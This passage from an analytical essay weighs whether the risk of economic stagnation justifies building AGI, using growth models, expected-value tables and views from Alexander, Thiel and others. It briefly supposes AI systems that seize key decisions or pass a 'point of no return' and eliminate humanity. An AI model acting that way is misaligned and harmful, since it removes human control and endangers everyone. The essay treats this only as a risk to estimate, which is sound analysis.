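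*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers another way AI could weaken the response to danger. If a very powerful AI with fixed values had taken over important decisions before anyone recognised a new danger, people might no longer be able to shift resources to safety. A plateau below AGI makes this less likely, because people would still be making most of those decisions.

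### If AI is the largest danger

On Ord's figures, AI accounts for more risk than everything else combined, and most of that risk would come from systems much more capable than today's. It is therefore mainly a transition risk, which a plateau would postpone and a permanent plateau would prevent. The argument for passing quickly through a dangerous stage is much weaker here because the world has not yet reached the most dangerous part.

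A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* made a similar point, that the argument may fail if AGI makes the peak of risk high enough. In the model, a world that stopped for good would be certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually, but at a risk of 0.1% a year, this would take a thousand years on average. The world could also stop for fifty years and then continue.

At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years carries about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe. If building superintelligence now carried a 10% risk, a ten-year delay would have to bring that below about 9% to improve the overall odds. That seems a small improvement to expect from a decade of safety research. If background risk were 1% a year, the delay would have to bring the risk from superintelligence almost to zero, but few people who study the subject think the world is already that dangerous.

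But the delay helps only if it makes the transition safer, and it may not. During a plateau, investors could lose interest, and safety teams could lose funding along with the rest of the field. When a new idea or cheaper chips ended the plateau, developers might make several years of progress in a few months, with open models following soon after. If faster transitions are riskier, this could be more dangerous than steady progress without a plateau.

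## The argument that stagnation is a reason to build AGI

Most arguments for building AGI start from what it could do, such as cure diseases or make people rich. A few writers, including Scott Alexander, the investor Peter Thiel and a pseudonymous essayist, argue instead that a civilisation without AGI would sooner or later stop advancing, and that this would be bad enough to justify a considerable risk. They disagree about what is wrong with stagnation and how much risk it justifies.

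### Alexander's 20% and 50%

In a review of a September 2023 debate on whether to pause AI development, Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20% (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2023). But if AI never arrived, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that within a hundred years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela".

He thought engineered diseases would be the most likely cause of death. If people avoided those, he expected economic stagnation, authoritarian politics and falling birth rates to wear down institutions over a few generations. He doesn't normally worry about such trends, because he expects some new technology to change the situation first. But he knew of only two technologies powerful enough to do that, AI and human genetic enhancement, and he thought genetic enhancement would be even easier to ban.

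Alexander thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of decline, and he was willing to try one. He used his figures to warn against giving up AI for good, and did not conclude that developers should hurry.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter went through the six sources Alexander had linked as evidence of decline. One was about technological progress slowing down, not collapsing. Another was about cost disease, the tendency of services such as teaching to get more expensive as other industries become more productive. Cost disease has accompanied two centuries of rapid growth, and a second commenter pointed out that growth causes it. In the source on birth rates and genetics, Alexander himself had argued that both problems were milder than many people feared. The first commenter called the six sources "an incredibly slender basis"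 for expecting progress to reverse.

The criticism seems right about social decline, but it doesn't address engineered diseases, which Alexander considered the larger danger. He never split the 50% between the two, so it is hard to say how much the criticism should lower it.

The 50% also applies only if AI never arrives, which Alexander thought unlikely. When he entered drastic limits on computing power into an online forecasting tool, the predicted date of the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, moved only from 2040 to 2070. That delay would mean 30 more years without advanced AI, and the risk over 30 years is much smaller than over a hundred.

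### Alexander's figures from 2026

In June 2026 Alexander published a longer list of probabilities on Astral Codex Ten. Several of them depend on AI passing a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to do so. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. Together these come to 20% + (30% × 80%), or 44%.

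| Year | Outcome | Condition | Alexander's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI destroys the world | None stated | About 20% |
| 2023 | Death or severe decline within a century | AI never arrives | Over 50% |
| 2026 | Elimination of humanity, or another permanent loss of its potential | AI passes the point of no return | 44% |
| 2026 | Humanity destroys itself by other means | A 30-year pause | About 15% |

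The 44% and the 50% cover different outcomes, so comparing them doesn't show that building AI is now about as dangerous as going without it. The 44% includes only permanent losses, whereas a country can recover from a disaster like the one in Venezuela, where the economy shrank by roughly three-quarters in the years after 2013. The 44% also includes nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that happen on the way to superintelligence, some of which might have happened anyway.

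The figure for a 30-year pause is a better comparison, though still rough. It consists of 5% each for biological weapons, nuclear weapons and a social decline "into oblivion". If the risk continued at that rate, the chance of disaster over a century would be about 40%. So Alexander may have become slightly less gloomy about a world without AI since 2023, or he may just be counting fewer kinds of decline.

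These numbers are uncertain, and he calls the ones for the pause "fake numbers". A 5% chance of self-destruction by nuclear weapons within 30 years implies a yearly risk about 170 times the one Ord gave for existential catastrophe from nuclear war in *The Precipice*. He also admits that he may be attached to his 20% for AI partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low. He still favours a pause. He thinks even a 30-year pause would probably do more good than harm, and that shorter pauses of about five years "seem like no-brainers".

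### Thiel's fear of a world without growth

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has argued for years that technology outside computing has hardly advanced since about 1970. One of his examples is travel, which got faster for centuries, then slowed when Concorde retired in 2003. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he described AI as the only exception. Without it, he said, "there's just nothing going on".

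Thiel's objection to stagnation is mainly political. He follows the philosopher René Girard, who thought that people copy one another's desires and so end up fighting over the same things. In a growing economy, many people can get what they want. If growth stops, one person's gain is another's loss, and Thiel expects politics to become crueller and more authoritarian. He accepts that AI may be dangerous but thinks a society with no growth is more dangerous.

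*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), an essay posted on a University of Washington faculty page, replies that Thiel’s idea of progress is narrow and romantic. It accepts that institutions have become rigid but argues that small improvements often add up to large changes.

Thiel's more recent writing opposes people who want to restrain AI. In *First Things*, a religious magazine, he and Sam Wolfe describe the Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator who uses fears about AI, nuclear war and the climate to justify worldwide authority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that on this view, campaigners for an AI moratorium are unknowingly helping such a ruler. Lichtenberg objects that this framing makes it impossible to discuss the details of AI regulation in good faith, and adds that the theory suits an investor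 whose companies benefit from light regulation. Thiel's financial interest is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about growth.

A bigger problem for Thiel's argument is that he doesn't expect very much from AI. He told Douthat that it was roughly as important as the internet in the late 1990s and that he wasn't sure it would end the stagnation. He suspects the world already has plenty of clever people and that progress is stuck for other reasons, such as too little tolerance for eccentrics. If so, AGI might not help much.

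### The loss of a long future

The third version appears in "Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed", an essay that the pseudonymous DanteTheAbstract entered in the EA Forum's *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition* (2025). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral priorities of our time. The essay states the argument most clearly, though it received no comments on the forum.

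The author thinks that people probably couldn't settle other star systems, end scarcity or protect themselves from every natural disaster without advanced AI. Without it, humanity might live on Earth for another 100,000 years about as well as it does now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed everyone. The author puts the value of that future at perhaps a billionth of what was possible. Extinction this century would be worth nothing, so stagnation and extinction would be almost equally bad compared with a future that achieved half of humanity's potential.

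The practical conclusions are mild. The author wants people to develop beneficial AI and safeguards together, and to count the risk of stagnation as one of the downsides of a pause.

### The argument in six premises

These versions can be combined into one argument:

1. Without AGI, technological and economic progress will eventually stop.
2. Lasting stagnation would be a grave loss.
3. AGI would probably prevent it.
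4. Nothing safer would prevent it.
5. If people wait, they may lose the chance to build AGI.
6. The risk from building AGI is smaller than the loss it would avoid.

Therefore, people should build AGI soon.

All six premises are open to dispute, and none of the three writers clearly defends them all. Thiel doubts that AI would end stagnation. Alexander accepts much of the argument but rejects its conclusion because he thinks a short pause would be safe. The sixth premise requires an estimate of how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe, and the essay doesn't give one.

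The fifth premise makes the argument urgent. Without it, the other premises support building AGI eventually, perhaps after a century of safety research. Many people who want to stop AI development now could agree with that. Even Yudkowsky does not think that nobody should ever build AGI.

The third and sixth premises are also in tension. An AI that could restart a whole civilisation's progress would have to be very powerful, and that power would make it dangerous. If AI is only about as important as the internet, it probably won't destroy the world or rescue it from stagnation. Anyone making the argument has to assume the same kind of AI in both premises.

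### Why a ceiling gives no reason to build AGI

The essay describes any failure to develop advanced AI, "deliberate or accidental", as a serious moral failure. This can't be right if the cause is a technical ceiling. If no method within reach produces AGI, nobody has done anything wrong by not producing it, and trying harder only wastes money. Stagnation might still be terrible, but it would be a reason to look for a way to escape it without AGI.

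The argument concerns a deliberate halt in AI development, which people could reverse. Thiel worries about treaties and moratoriums, and Alexander was reviewing a debate about a pause.

People may also be able to remove a ceiling that comes from a shortage of money or electricity. If investors lost interest and training runs stopped growing, a government that accepted the six premises would have a reason to build power stations or pay for the research itself. Since people may be able to overcome an obstacle they didn't choose, "avoidable" is a better test than "chosen".

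People sometimes argue that developers should hurry to build AGI because AI progress may soon stall. That makes sense only if progress would stall because of something developers could get ahead of by hurrying, such as investors running out of patience. If the technology itself has a limit, hurrying would only bring developers to it sooner.

### What the chance of a ceiling does to the case

In practice nobody knows for certain whether AGI is within reach. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund an AGI project, and let

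- q be the probability that AGI is reachable,
- p be the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe if the project reaches it,
- G be the gain if AGI goes well,
- L be the loss if there is a catastrophe, and
- c be the cost of trying, which the government pays either way.

G and L are both measured against a world that never builds AGI. The expected value of the project is

q[(1 − p)G − pL] − c

This example uses G = 100, L = 300, p = 0.2 and c = 5. If AGI is reachable, its expected value is (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = 20. The project is then worth (0.5 × 20) − 5 = +5 when q is 0.5, and (0.2 × 20) − 5 = −1 when q is 0.2. It breaks even when q is 0.25. The table shows the results for other values of p and q.

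| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | +7 | −1 | −5 | −20 |
| q = 0.5 | +25 | +5 | −5 | −43 |
| q = 0.95 | +52 | +14 | −5 | −77 |

When p is 0.2, the project is worth its cost unless the chance of a ceiling is too high. At p = 0.25, the gains and dangers of AGI cancel out, so the government loses exactly what it spends, whatever q is. At p = 0.44, Alexander's combined figure, the dangers outweigh the gains, so the project gets worse as AGI becomes more reachable, and a ceiling would protect people.

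The chance of a ceiling affects how large the stakes are, and it can defeat the case for investing. It doesn't determine whether the gains of AGI outweigh its dangers, which depends on p, G and L.

A technical ceiling probably doesn't defeat the case in reality, because the chance of a permanent one below AGI seems to be under 1%. So q is close to 1 for a society that can wait, but lower for anyone with a deadline. Alexander gives only even odds of AGI by 2034, so a lender who needs to be repaid in the early 2030s should worry much more about q than a government planning for the next century.

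The cost is also probably small compared with a gain that would transform civilisation. If c were 0.1 instead of 5, the project would break even at a q of 0.5%. Developers sell products along the way, and if revenue from these products covered the whole cost, c would be zero and q would no longer affect whether the project was worthwhile.

The danger p depends partly on how carefully developers work. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, assuming the present level of safety work. He would raise it to 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. With p at 0.5, reaching AGI in the example would be worth −100. Even someone who accepts the argument from stagnation therefore has strong reasons to oppose building AGI carelessly.

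### How bad stagnation has to be

The numbers in the example are somewhat unfavorable to the argument. If a catastrophe subtracts 300 points and success adds 100, a world without AGI is already worth three-quarters as much as the best outcome. Someone who considers stagnation a grave loss would put that fraction much lower, and would therefore think a catastrophe destroys less.

Ignoring the cost of trying, AGI is worth building if p is below G/(G + L). This limit is 25% in the example and would be 50% if the gain and the loss were equal. In the essay, success is worth half of humanity's potential and stagnation a billionth of it, so G is about 0.5 and L is 0.000000001. With those values, the limit is about 99.9999998%, so people should build AGI even if it would almost certainly kill everyone.

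The author doesn't draw this conclusion, and hardly anyone would accept it. It follows from valuing stagnation at almost nothing and from comparing AGI now with no AGI ever. If people could build AGI later at lower risk, waiting would be far better than accepting near-certain extinction today.

### When q and p are linked

The example also treats q and p as independent, but whatever makes AGI hard to reach may also make it safer or more dangerous. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is easy, a 20% chance that it is hard but reachable, and a 50% chance that it is out of reach, so q is still 0.5. If progress then slows and researchers learn that AGI is not easy, the chance that it is reachable falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The example's other figures stay the same.

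| Assumption | p if AGI is easy | p if AGI is hard | Value at first | Value once easy AGI is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty makes no difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | +5 | +0.7 |
| Hard AGI is safer | 0.3 | 0.05 | +5 | +18 |
| Hard AGI is more dangerous | 0.1 | 0.35 | +5 | −16 |

The average risk is 20% in every row, so the project starts with the same value in each. After the bad news about q, its value more than triples if hard AGI is safer, even though AGI has become less likely. If hard AGI is more dangerous, the project is no longer worth funding.

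Alexander's views support the assumption that hard AGI is safer. He expects worlds with longer timelines to have more successful safety research and more warning shots, meaning AI disasters or near-disasters that frighten people into taking the danger seriously. However, a long plateau could end in a sudden jump in ability.

Which is more likely probably depends on why AGI was hard to build. If AI had to learn judgement slowly from doing real work, researchers would have years to study each system before the next one arrived, but they might have only months if a single idea had been missing.

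## Whether progress would stop without AGI

Anyone who wants AGI as a cure for stagnation has to believe that progress would stop without it and that nothing safer would keep progress going. Growth in rich countries has slowed since about 1970. Economists have good reasons to expect further slowing, but a complete stop is harder to predict. In the best-known economic model of a complete stop, growth takes more than a century to fade away, and people could try several ways to keep it going in the meantime.

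### The slowdown since 1970

Some improvements can happen only once. Gordon (2016), an economist at Northwestern University, points out in *The end of economic growth* that no American home had electric wiring in 1880 but nearly every urban home had it by 1940. Between the Civil War and the 1970s, life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72. Later inventions have mostly improved entertainment, communications and computing, on which Americans spent only about 7% of GDP in 2014. Gordon considers total factor productivity the best guide to the pace of innovation. Since 1970, it has grown barely a third as fast as it did between 1920 and 1970.

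He also expects growth to slow for reasons other than a lack of inventions. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he lists six "headwinds", including demography, inequality and debt, which could cut America's long-run growth to half or less of the 1.9% a year it averaged from 1860 to 2007.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave a similar account in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He thought America had grown quickly by using up easy opportunities, such as free land and millions of clever children who had little schooling. But Cowen and Gordon disagree about the future. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, contrasts Gordon's talk of growth ending with the subtitle of Cowen's book, in which Cowen predicts that America will eventually feel better.

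Neither describes a world in which progress has stopped. At half of 1.9% a year, incomes would still double in under 75 years. A fair standard for a near-stop seems to be the period between AD 1 and 1820, when Western economies grew by 0.06% a year, according to an estimate Gordon cites. At that rate, doubling takes more than a thousand years.

### More researchers for the same growth

The strongest evidence that growth will keep slowing is that a given amount of growth takes more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided American TFP growth in each decade by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing spending on research and development (R&D), software and other creative work by the pay of highly educated workers. It has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has fallen somewhat. Growth per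 researcher has therefore fallen 41-fold, or by half every 13 years.

They found the same pattern in narrower fields. Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity also fell for most crops and medical treatments and at more than 85% of the firms in the sample. But one measure of cotton yields showed research getting more productive, and cancer research seems to have got easier from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it got harder. Clancy reviews other studies in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder.

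### How research effort turns into growth

Growth economists often describe this with a short formula. Let A be the level of technology, S the amount of research effort and k a constant. The yearly growth of technology is

growth = k × S / A^b

The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 3, then each time technology doubles, the same percentage growth takes eight times as much research. For growth to stay constant, S has to rise as fast as A^b, and A^b rises b times as fast as A. In the long run, therefore,

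growth of technology = growth of research effort / b

Bloom and colleagues estimate b at 3.4 for the American economy. Research effort there grew 4.3% a year, so the formula gives growth of about 1.3% a year, which is close to the actual average, as it should be, because b comes from the same data. For computer chips, b is only 0.2. Chip research gets less productive quickly because chips improve by 35% a year, not because ideas about chips are especially scarce.

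If b is 3 and research effort grows by 1% a year, technology eventually improves by 0.33% a year. If effort stays constant, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The table assumes that b is 3 and that technology now improves by 1% a year.

| Research effort | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Technology after 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.5 times today's | Growth stays at 1.3% |
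| Grows 1% a year | 0.56% | 0.44% | 1.8 times | Growth settles at 0.33% |
| Stays constant | 0.40% | 0.25% | 1.6 times | Growth fades towards zero |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.28% | 0.13% | 1.4 times | Technology stops at 1.6 times today's |

With constant effort, growth would take about 520 years to fall to the pre-industrial rate of 0.06%. The value of b is uncertain, though. Most firm-level estimates are close to 1, which would make growth fade much more slowly.

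### What happens if the population shrinks

Research effort has grown partly because the population has grown and partly because a larger share of people do research. SIEPR's *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress* notes that this share cannot rise forever. The population may also stop growing soon. The economist Dean Spears said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from about six in 1800. The United Nations expects the average to reach two in 2064 and the world's population to peak in 2084.

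*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) models a permanent decline in population. If the population falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of research at today's level, so technology approaches a limit. Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Bloom's co-authors, finds that income per person would level off at 60 to 90% above the present while the population gradually disappears, a result he calls the "Empty Planet". In the version with b at 3, growth falls to the pre-industrial rate after about 160 years.

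That date is too early for the real world, where the decline hasn't started. If research effort grew 2% a year until 2084 and then fell 1% a year, growth would reach the pre-industrial rate in about 2235, and technology would level off at 2.4 times its present level.

Robin Hanson, another economist at George Mason, expects the trouble sooner. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that population will peak in about 30 years and that innovation will then "grind to a halt", perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives first. He argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that the number of innovations a year depends on the size of the economy, so an economy at half its peak would produce at most half as many. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects the population to grow again eventually as high-fertility groups such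 as the Amish come to make up more of it, so he is forecasting a very long pause rather than a permanent end to innovation.

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make the best-known recent case against depopulation in their book *After the Spike*. According to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways from "After the Spike"* (2025), they argue that depopulation threatens social as well as technological progress. Population Matters, a British campaign group, objects in a reply also titled *After the Spike* (2025) that the link between population and innovation comes from a model and is "not a demonstration".

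A link between population decline and slower progress would be hard to test. Eastern Europe lost about 18 million people between 1992 and 2016, and Latvia has lost nearly 30% of its population, according to the Niskanen Center's *The global fertility collapse*. Latvia still got much richer, partly because it could use ideas from other countries. If the whole world's population shrank, there would be no outside source of ideas. But only about one person in a thousand worldwide works as a researcher, so research effort could keep growing for decades after the population peaks if more people in China, India and Africa had the chance to become researchers.

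### Whether ideas are really the problem

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of new ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. If seed companies invented better wheat every year and farmers didn't buy it, yields would stall and wheat research would appear to be failing.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by counting patents at all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending have risen on average, and firms with more new patents still grow faster. But the growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* adds that firms now produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents per research dollar as in 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text is unlike earlier patents but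 similar to later ones.

The article attributes the slowdown to markets. Less productive firms have gained market share, and firms that lag behind their industry's leaders catch up less often than they used to. Nobody is sure why, but possible reasons include powerful incumbents, regulation and poor investment decisions.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because American law made them easier to get and more valuable starting in the 1980s, and companies also file them to fend off lawsuits. Fort and colleagues have probably shown that b is lower than Bloom's data suggest, but not that it is zero.

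If they are right, the argument for AGI is weaker in two ways. Governments could raise growth without AI by making markets more competitive, and AGI might do less to restore growth than its supporters hope. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington think tank EIG, argues that millions of AI researchers would not automatically cause a boom if new ideas fail to spread between firms.

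Other critics think the slowdown is exaggerated or already over. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* points out that most inventions combine older ones, as the smartphone combined telephones, microprocessors and satellite navigation. A larger stock of inventions gives inventors more to combine, which may offset some of the difficulty of finding new ones. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one economist's view that American firms have started to benefit from their investment in AI.

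It is too early to say that the productivity slowdown is over. American output per hour grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The latest official figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. But CSIS attributes much of the rise to firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment, grew only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity had sped up by 2024. One year of TFP data is very noisy, so this doesn't show that AI has failed to raise productivity.

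### What stalled AI would do for research

AI that stopped improving could still help people do more research. Suppose it multiplied research effort by ten, and both the AI and the number of researchers then stayed the same. With b at 3, growth would jump from 1% to 10% a year and then fall as the easier ideas ran out. After 30 years, growth would be back at 1% and still falling, and technology would be at 2.15 times (the cube root of 10) its present level.

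The jump would be less sudden in reality because laboratories and firms take years to adopt new tools, but this delay doesn't affect the eventual gain. The gain also doesn't change much if people and AIs sometimes duplicate each other's work. In Jones's second set of numbers, which allows for duplication, a tenfold increase raises technology by a factor of about 2.4.

A one-off boost to research effort would do little to delay stagnation. If research effort rose tenfold and then shrank 1% a year with the population, technology would level off at 3.1 times its present level, instead of 1.6 times without the boost. People would end up much richer, but growth would still fall to the pre-industrial rate after about 185 years instead of 160.

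A plateau limits what each AI can do, but people could still run more copies. If the number of AI researchers kept growing by 10% a year, the formula gives growth of 3.3% a year for as long as that continued. Even between 1920 and 1970, American output per hour grew by only 2.8% a year.

That works only if AI can do every part of the research. If people or physical experiments still have to do some of it at the old speed, they limit how fast the whole project goes, however many copies there are. When AI does the other parts instantly and for nothing, the limits are:

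| Share of research work that AI cannot do | Greatest increase in research speed | Eventual gain in technology, with b at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 2.15 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 4.6 times |
| None | No limit | No limit |

Economists call the slow parts "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that if American firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used machines for any new task, the country would have lost 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. The tasks that people still did by hand would have held everything else back.

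That is close to what would happen in an AI plateau, when AI gets cheaper and faster but does no new kinds of work. The 87% is too high for a plateau, though, since engineers could still automate tasks with ordinary software and machinery. The figure is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated each year.

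Some people who expect AI to keep improving think economists overstate the importance of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to this question. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 13% by 2040 even if AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as computers have. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, because its author expects automation to happen sooner. In a plateau, the economists' argument would be much stronger, since AI would by definition never learn to do the remaining tasks.

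### Mathematics, medicine and the need for experiments

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI could speed up mathematics for as long as people kept adding copies. AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP without any laboratory equipment, and a computer can check such proofs. Thousands of copies can try different approaches at once, and only one has to succeed. People still choose most of the problems, though. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes this point about research in general, where computers can invert a matrix very quickly but someone has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

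AI research is a less extreme case, because researchers have to run experiments on expensive chips. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their past rate, which gives an idea of the boost in a field that suits AI unusually well. If today's AI doubled research effort in every field and then stalled, technology would eventually be about 26% more advanced than otherwise. If technology normally advances 1% a year, that is about 23 years of progress.

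Most of the economy depends on research that involves physical things. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test on patients. If an AI designed it in an afternoon, the trials would still take seven years, so the whole process would be only 1.4 times as fast. More copies of the AI wouldn't help, because testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years. Particle accelerators, field trials of crops and tests of new reactors have similar limits.

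But AI can get more out of each experiment. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. An AI that picked successful drugs twice as often would double the number of new medicines without making any trial shorter. The TasteVal results suggest this is possible, since the best model chose its experiments more efficiently than the human experts did. AI can also replace some experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins that biologists used to spend months or years working out in a laboratory.

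This evidence supports the one-off boost for most science and continued growth for mathematics and some kinds of software. A reasonable guess is that AI stalled at about its present level would eventually multiply research effort across the economy by between two and ten. That would leave technology 1.3 to 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. If AI stalled only after learning to choose good research problems and run a laboratory, it could add much more, but by then it would be close to AGI.

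### Tool AI

Tool AI is capable AI that developers keep narrow or dependent on human direction so that it is not AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a version of it in his essay "Keep the Future Human". Sharpe summarises the rule in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* as allowing an AI to be highly autonomous, general or intelligent, or any two of these, but not all three. AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow and has no autonomy. A self-driving car is intelligent and autonomous but can only drive.

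Sharpe hopes such tools will cure diseases and speed up science without the same danger of extinction. Some of this could happen very soon with tools that already exist. More specialised tools might take a few years each.

The usual objection is that tools turn into AGI. Sharpe's own example shows how easily this happens. He counts large language models as intelligent and general but not autonomous, and developers have since built them into agents that work alone on tasks that would take a person a week. A customer who has to approve every step will pay more for a system that needs less approval, and an army may fear that a rival's weapons will react faster than its own. Sharpe admits that he does not know how to stop enough companies and governments from giving in to these pressures.

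In the growth model, people are always one of the weak links with tool AI because they remain in charge. If they do 10% of the research work, technology improves by a factor of 2.15, and improving it by the same factor again requires cutting their share to 1%. To sustain growth this way, developers would have to keep reducing the human share until the tool was effectively AGI. Tool AI could therefore greatly improve living standards, but it could not sustain progress indefinitely by itself.

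### Smarter people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest making people more intelligent in the meantime. For example, parents could choose among embryos by their genes, and doctors might one day edit genes or enhance adult brains.

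Small changes in average intelligence could matter a lot. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, raising everyone's score by five points would nearly triple the share of people above 145. If research depended mainly on such people, research effort would also nearly triple, and technology would eventually be about 40% more advanced.

But a child conceived in 2027 will not be doing research until the 2050s. Even then, embryo selection would affect few people unless it became cheap and popular. Existing genetic tests also predict intelligence poorly, and nobody knows how to enhance an adult brain much. Many people object to such methods on moral grounds.

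Enhancing human intelligence might also lead to AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that smarter people could eventually work out how to build superintelligence safely, so they see enhancement more as preparation for AGI than as a substitute for it. Smarter people could equally use their abilities to build AGI sooner.

### Better science and easier building

Governments could also get more from the researchers they already have by funding people instead of detailed proposals, cutting the time scientists spend on grant applications, and paying for more attempts to repeat important experiments. These reforms could begin within a year or two, but their effect on technology might take decades to show. If they doubled what each researcher achieved, which would be a remarkable success, technology would gain 26%, the same as if AI doubled research effort.

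Asterisk's article raises the objection that reformers may be fixing the wrong problem. If good ideas already go unused, better laboratories will produce more unused ideas, and governments should work on competition first.

Eli Dourado, an economist who studies technology policy, takes this further in *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*. He argues that stagnation will continue however good AI gets unless governments make clinical trials cheaper and make it easier to build homes, power stations and railways. These reforms could raise living standards within a decade, and none of them could turn into AGI. But they have been possible for many years, and those who benefit from the current rules keep defending them. Like the other reforms, they would give the economy a one-time lift, though this might take several decades in a poor or badly governed country.

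### Keeping the population from shrinking

Population policy works much more slowly but would do more to keep growth going. With a stable population and constant research effort, growth would take 520 years to fall to the pre-industrial rate, compared with 160 years if both shrank by 1% a year. Keeping both stable would thus delay the fall by 360 years, while a tenfold boost from AI would delay it by 25.

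A growing population would be even better for growth, but only up to a point. To keep technology improving by 1% a year with b at 3, research effort would have to grow by 3% a year. If all of that growth came from a larger population, there would be about 160 billion people in a century.

Governments have tried cash payments, cheap childcare and long parental leave, mostly with small effects. Birth rates can recover without much help. The Niskanen Center notes that American fertility fell below two children per woman in the early 1970s and later returned almost to the replacement level, though it has since fallen again. Coercion might work better than payments, but it would be wrong. Population Matters is right that millions of women still cannot choose freely how many children to have.

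Jones's model gives a reason not to wait. In one version, parents choose how many children to have without considering that those children might have useful ideas. If a government corrects for this early, the population and living standards can both keep growing, but if it waits too long, even the best policy still available leads to the Empty Planet. Jones doesn't claim to know when it would be too late, but it probably isn't yet, since the world's population is still growing.

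## Whether lasting stagnation is as bad as extinction

If progress would eventually stop without AGI, risking extinction to prevent that would make sense only if stagnation were a loss on a similar scale. Some philosophers think it would be. The comparison depends largely on whether the stagnation ever ends and whether it is bad that people who could have lived are never born.

### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

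In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning that its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest possible. He distinguished four outcomes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it levels off, or collapses and doesn't recover.
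- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that permanently wastes most of the possible value.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord describes existential risks as risks of irrevocably destroying humanity's long-term potential. He does not count an event as an existential catastrophe if humanity could still achieve more than about a tenth of what it otherwise would have.

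The two definitions classify a civilisation that could advance but doesn't differently, because Bostrom's category depends on what actually happens and Ord's depends on what is still possible. On Ord's definition, a thousand years without growth is not an existential catastrophe if a later generation could restart it.

### Where the billionth comes from

In the essay on longtermism and AI, DanteTheAbstract valued 100,000 stagnant years on Earth at a billionth of what was possible. That figure is illustrative, and the true share depends on how good a future humanity could otherwise have had.

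| Future that people could have had | Share of it in 100,000 stagnant years |
|---|---|
| A million years on Earth | 1 in 10 |
| A billion years on Earth | 1 in 10,000 |
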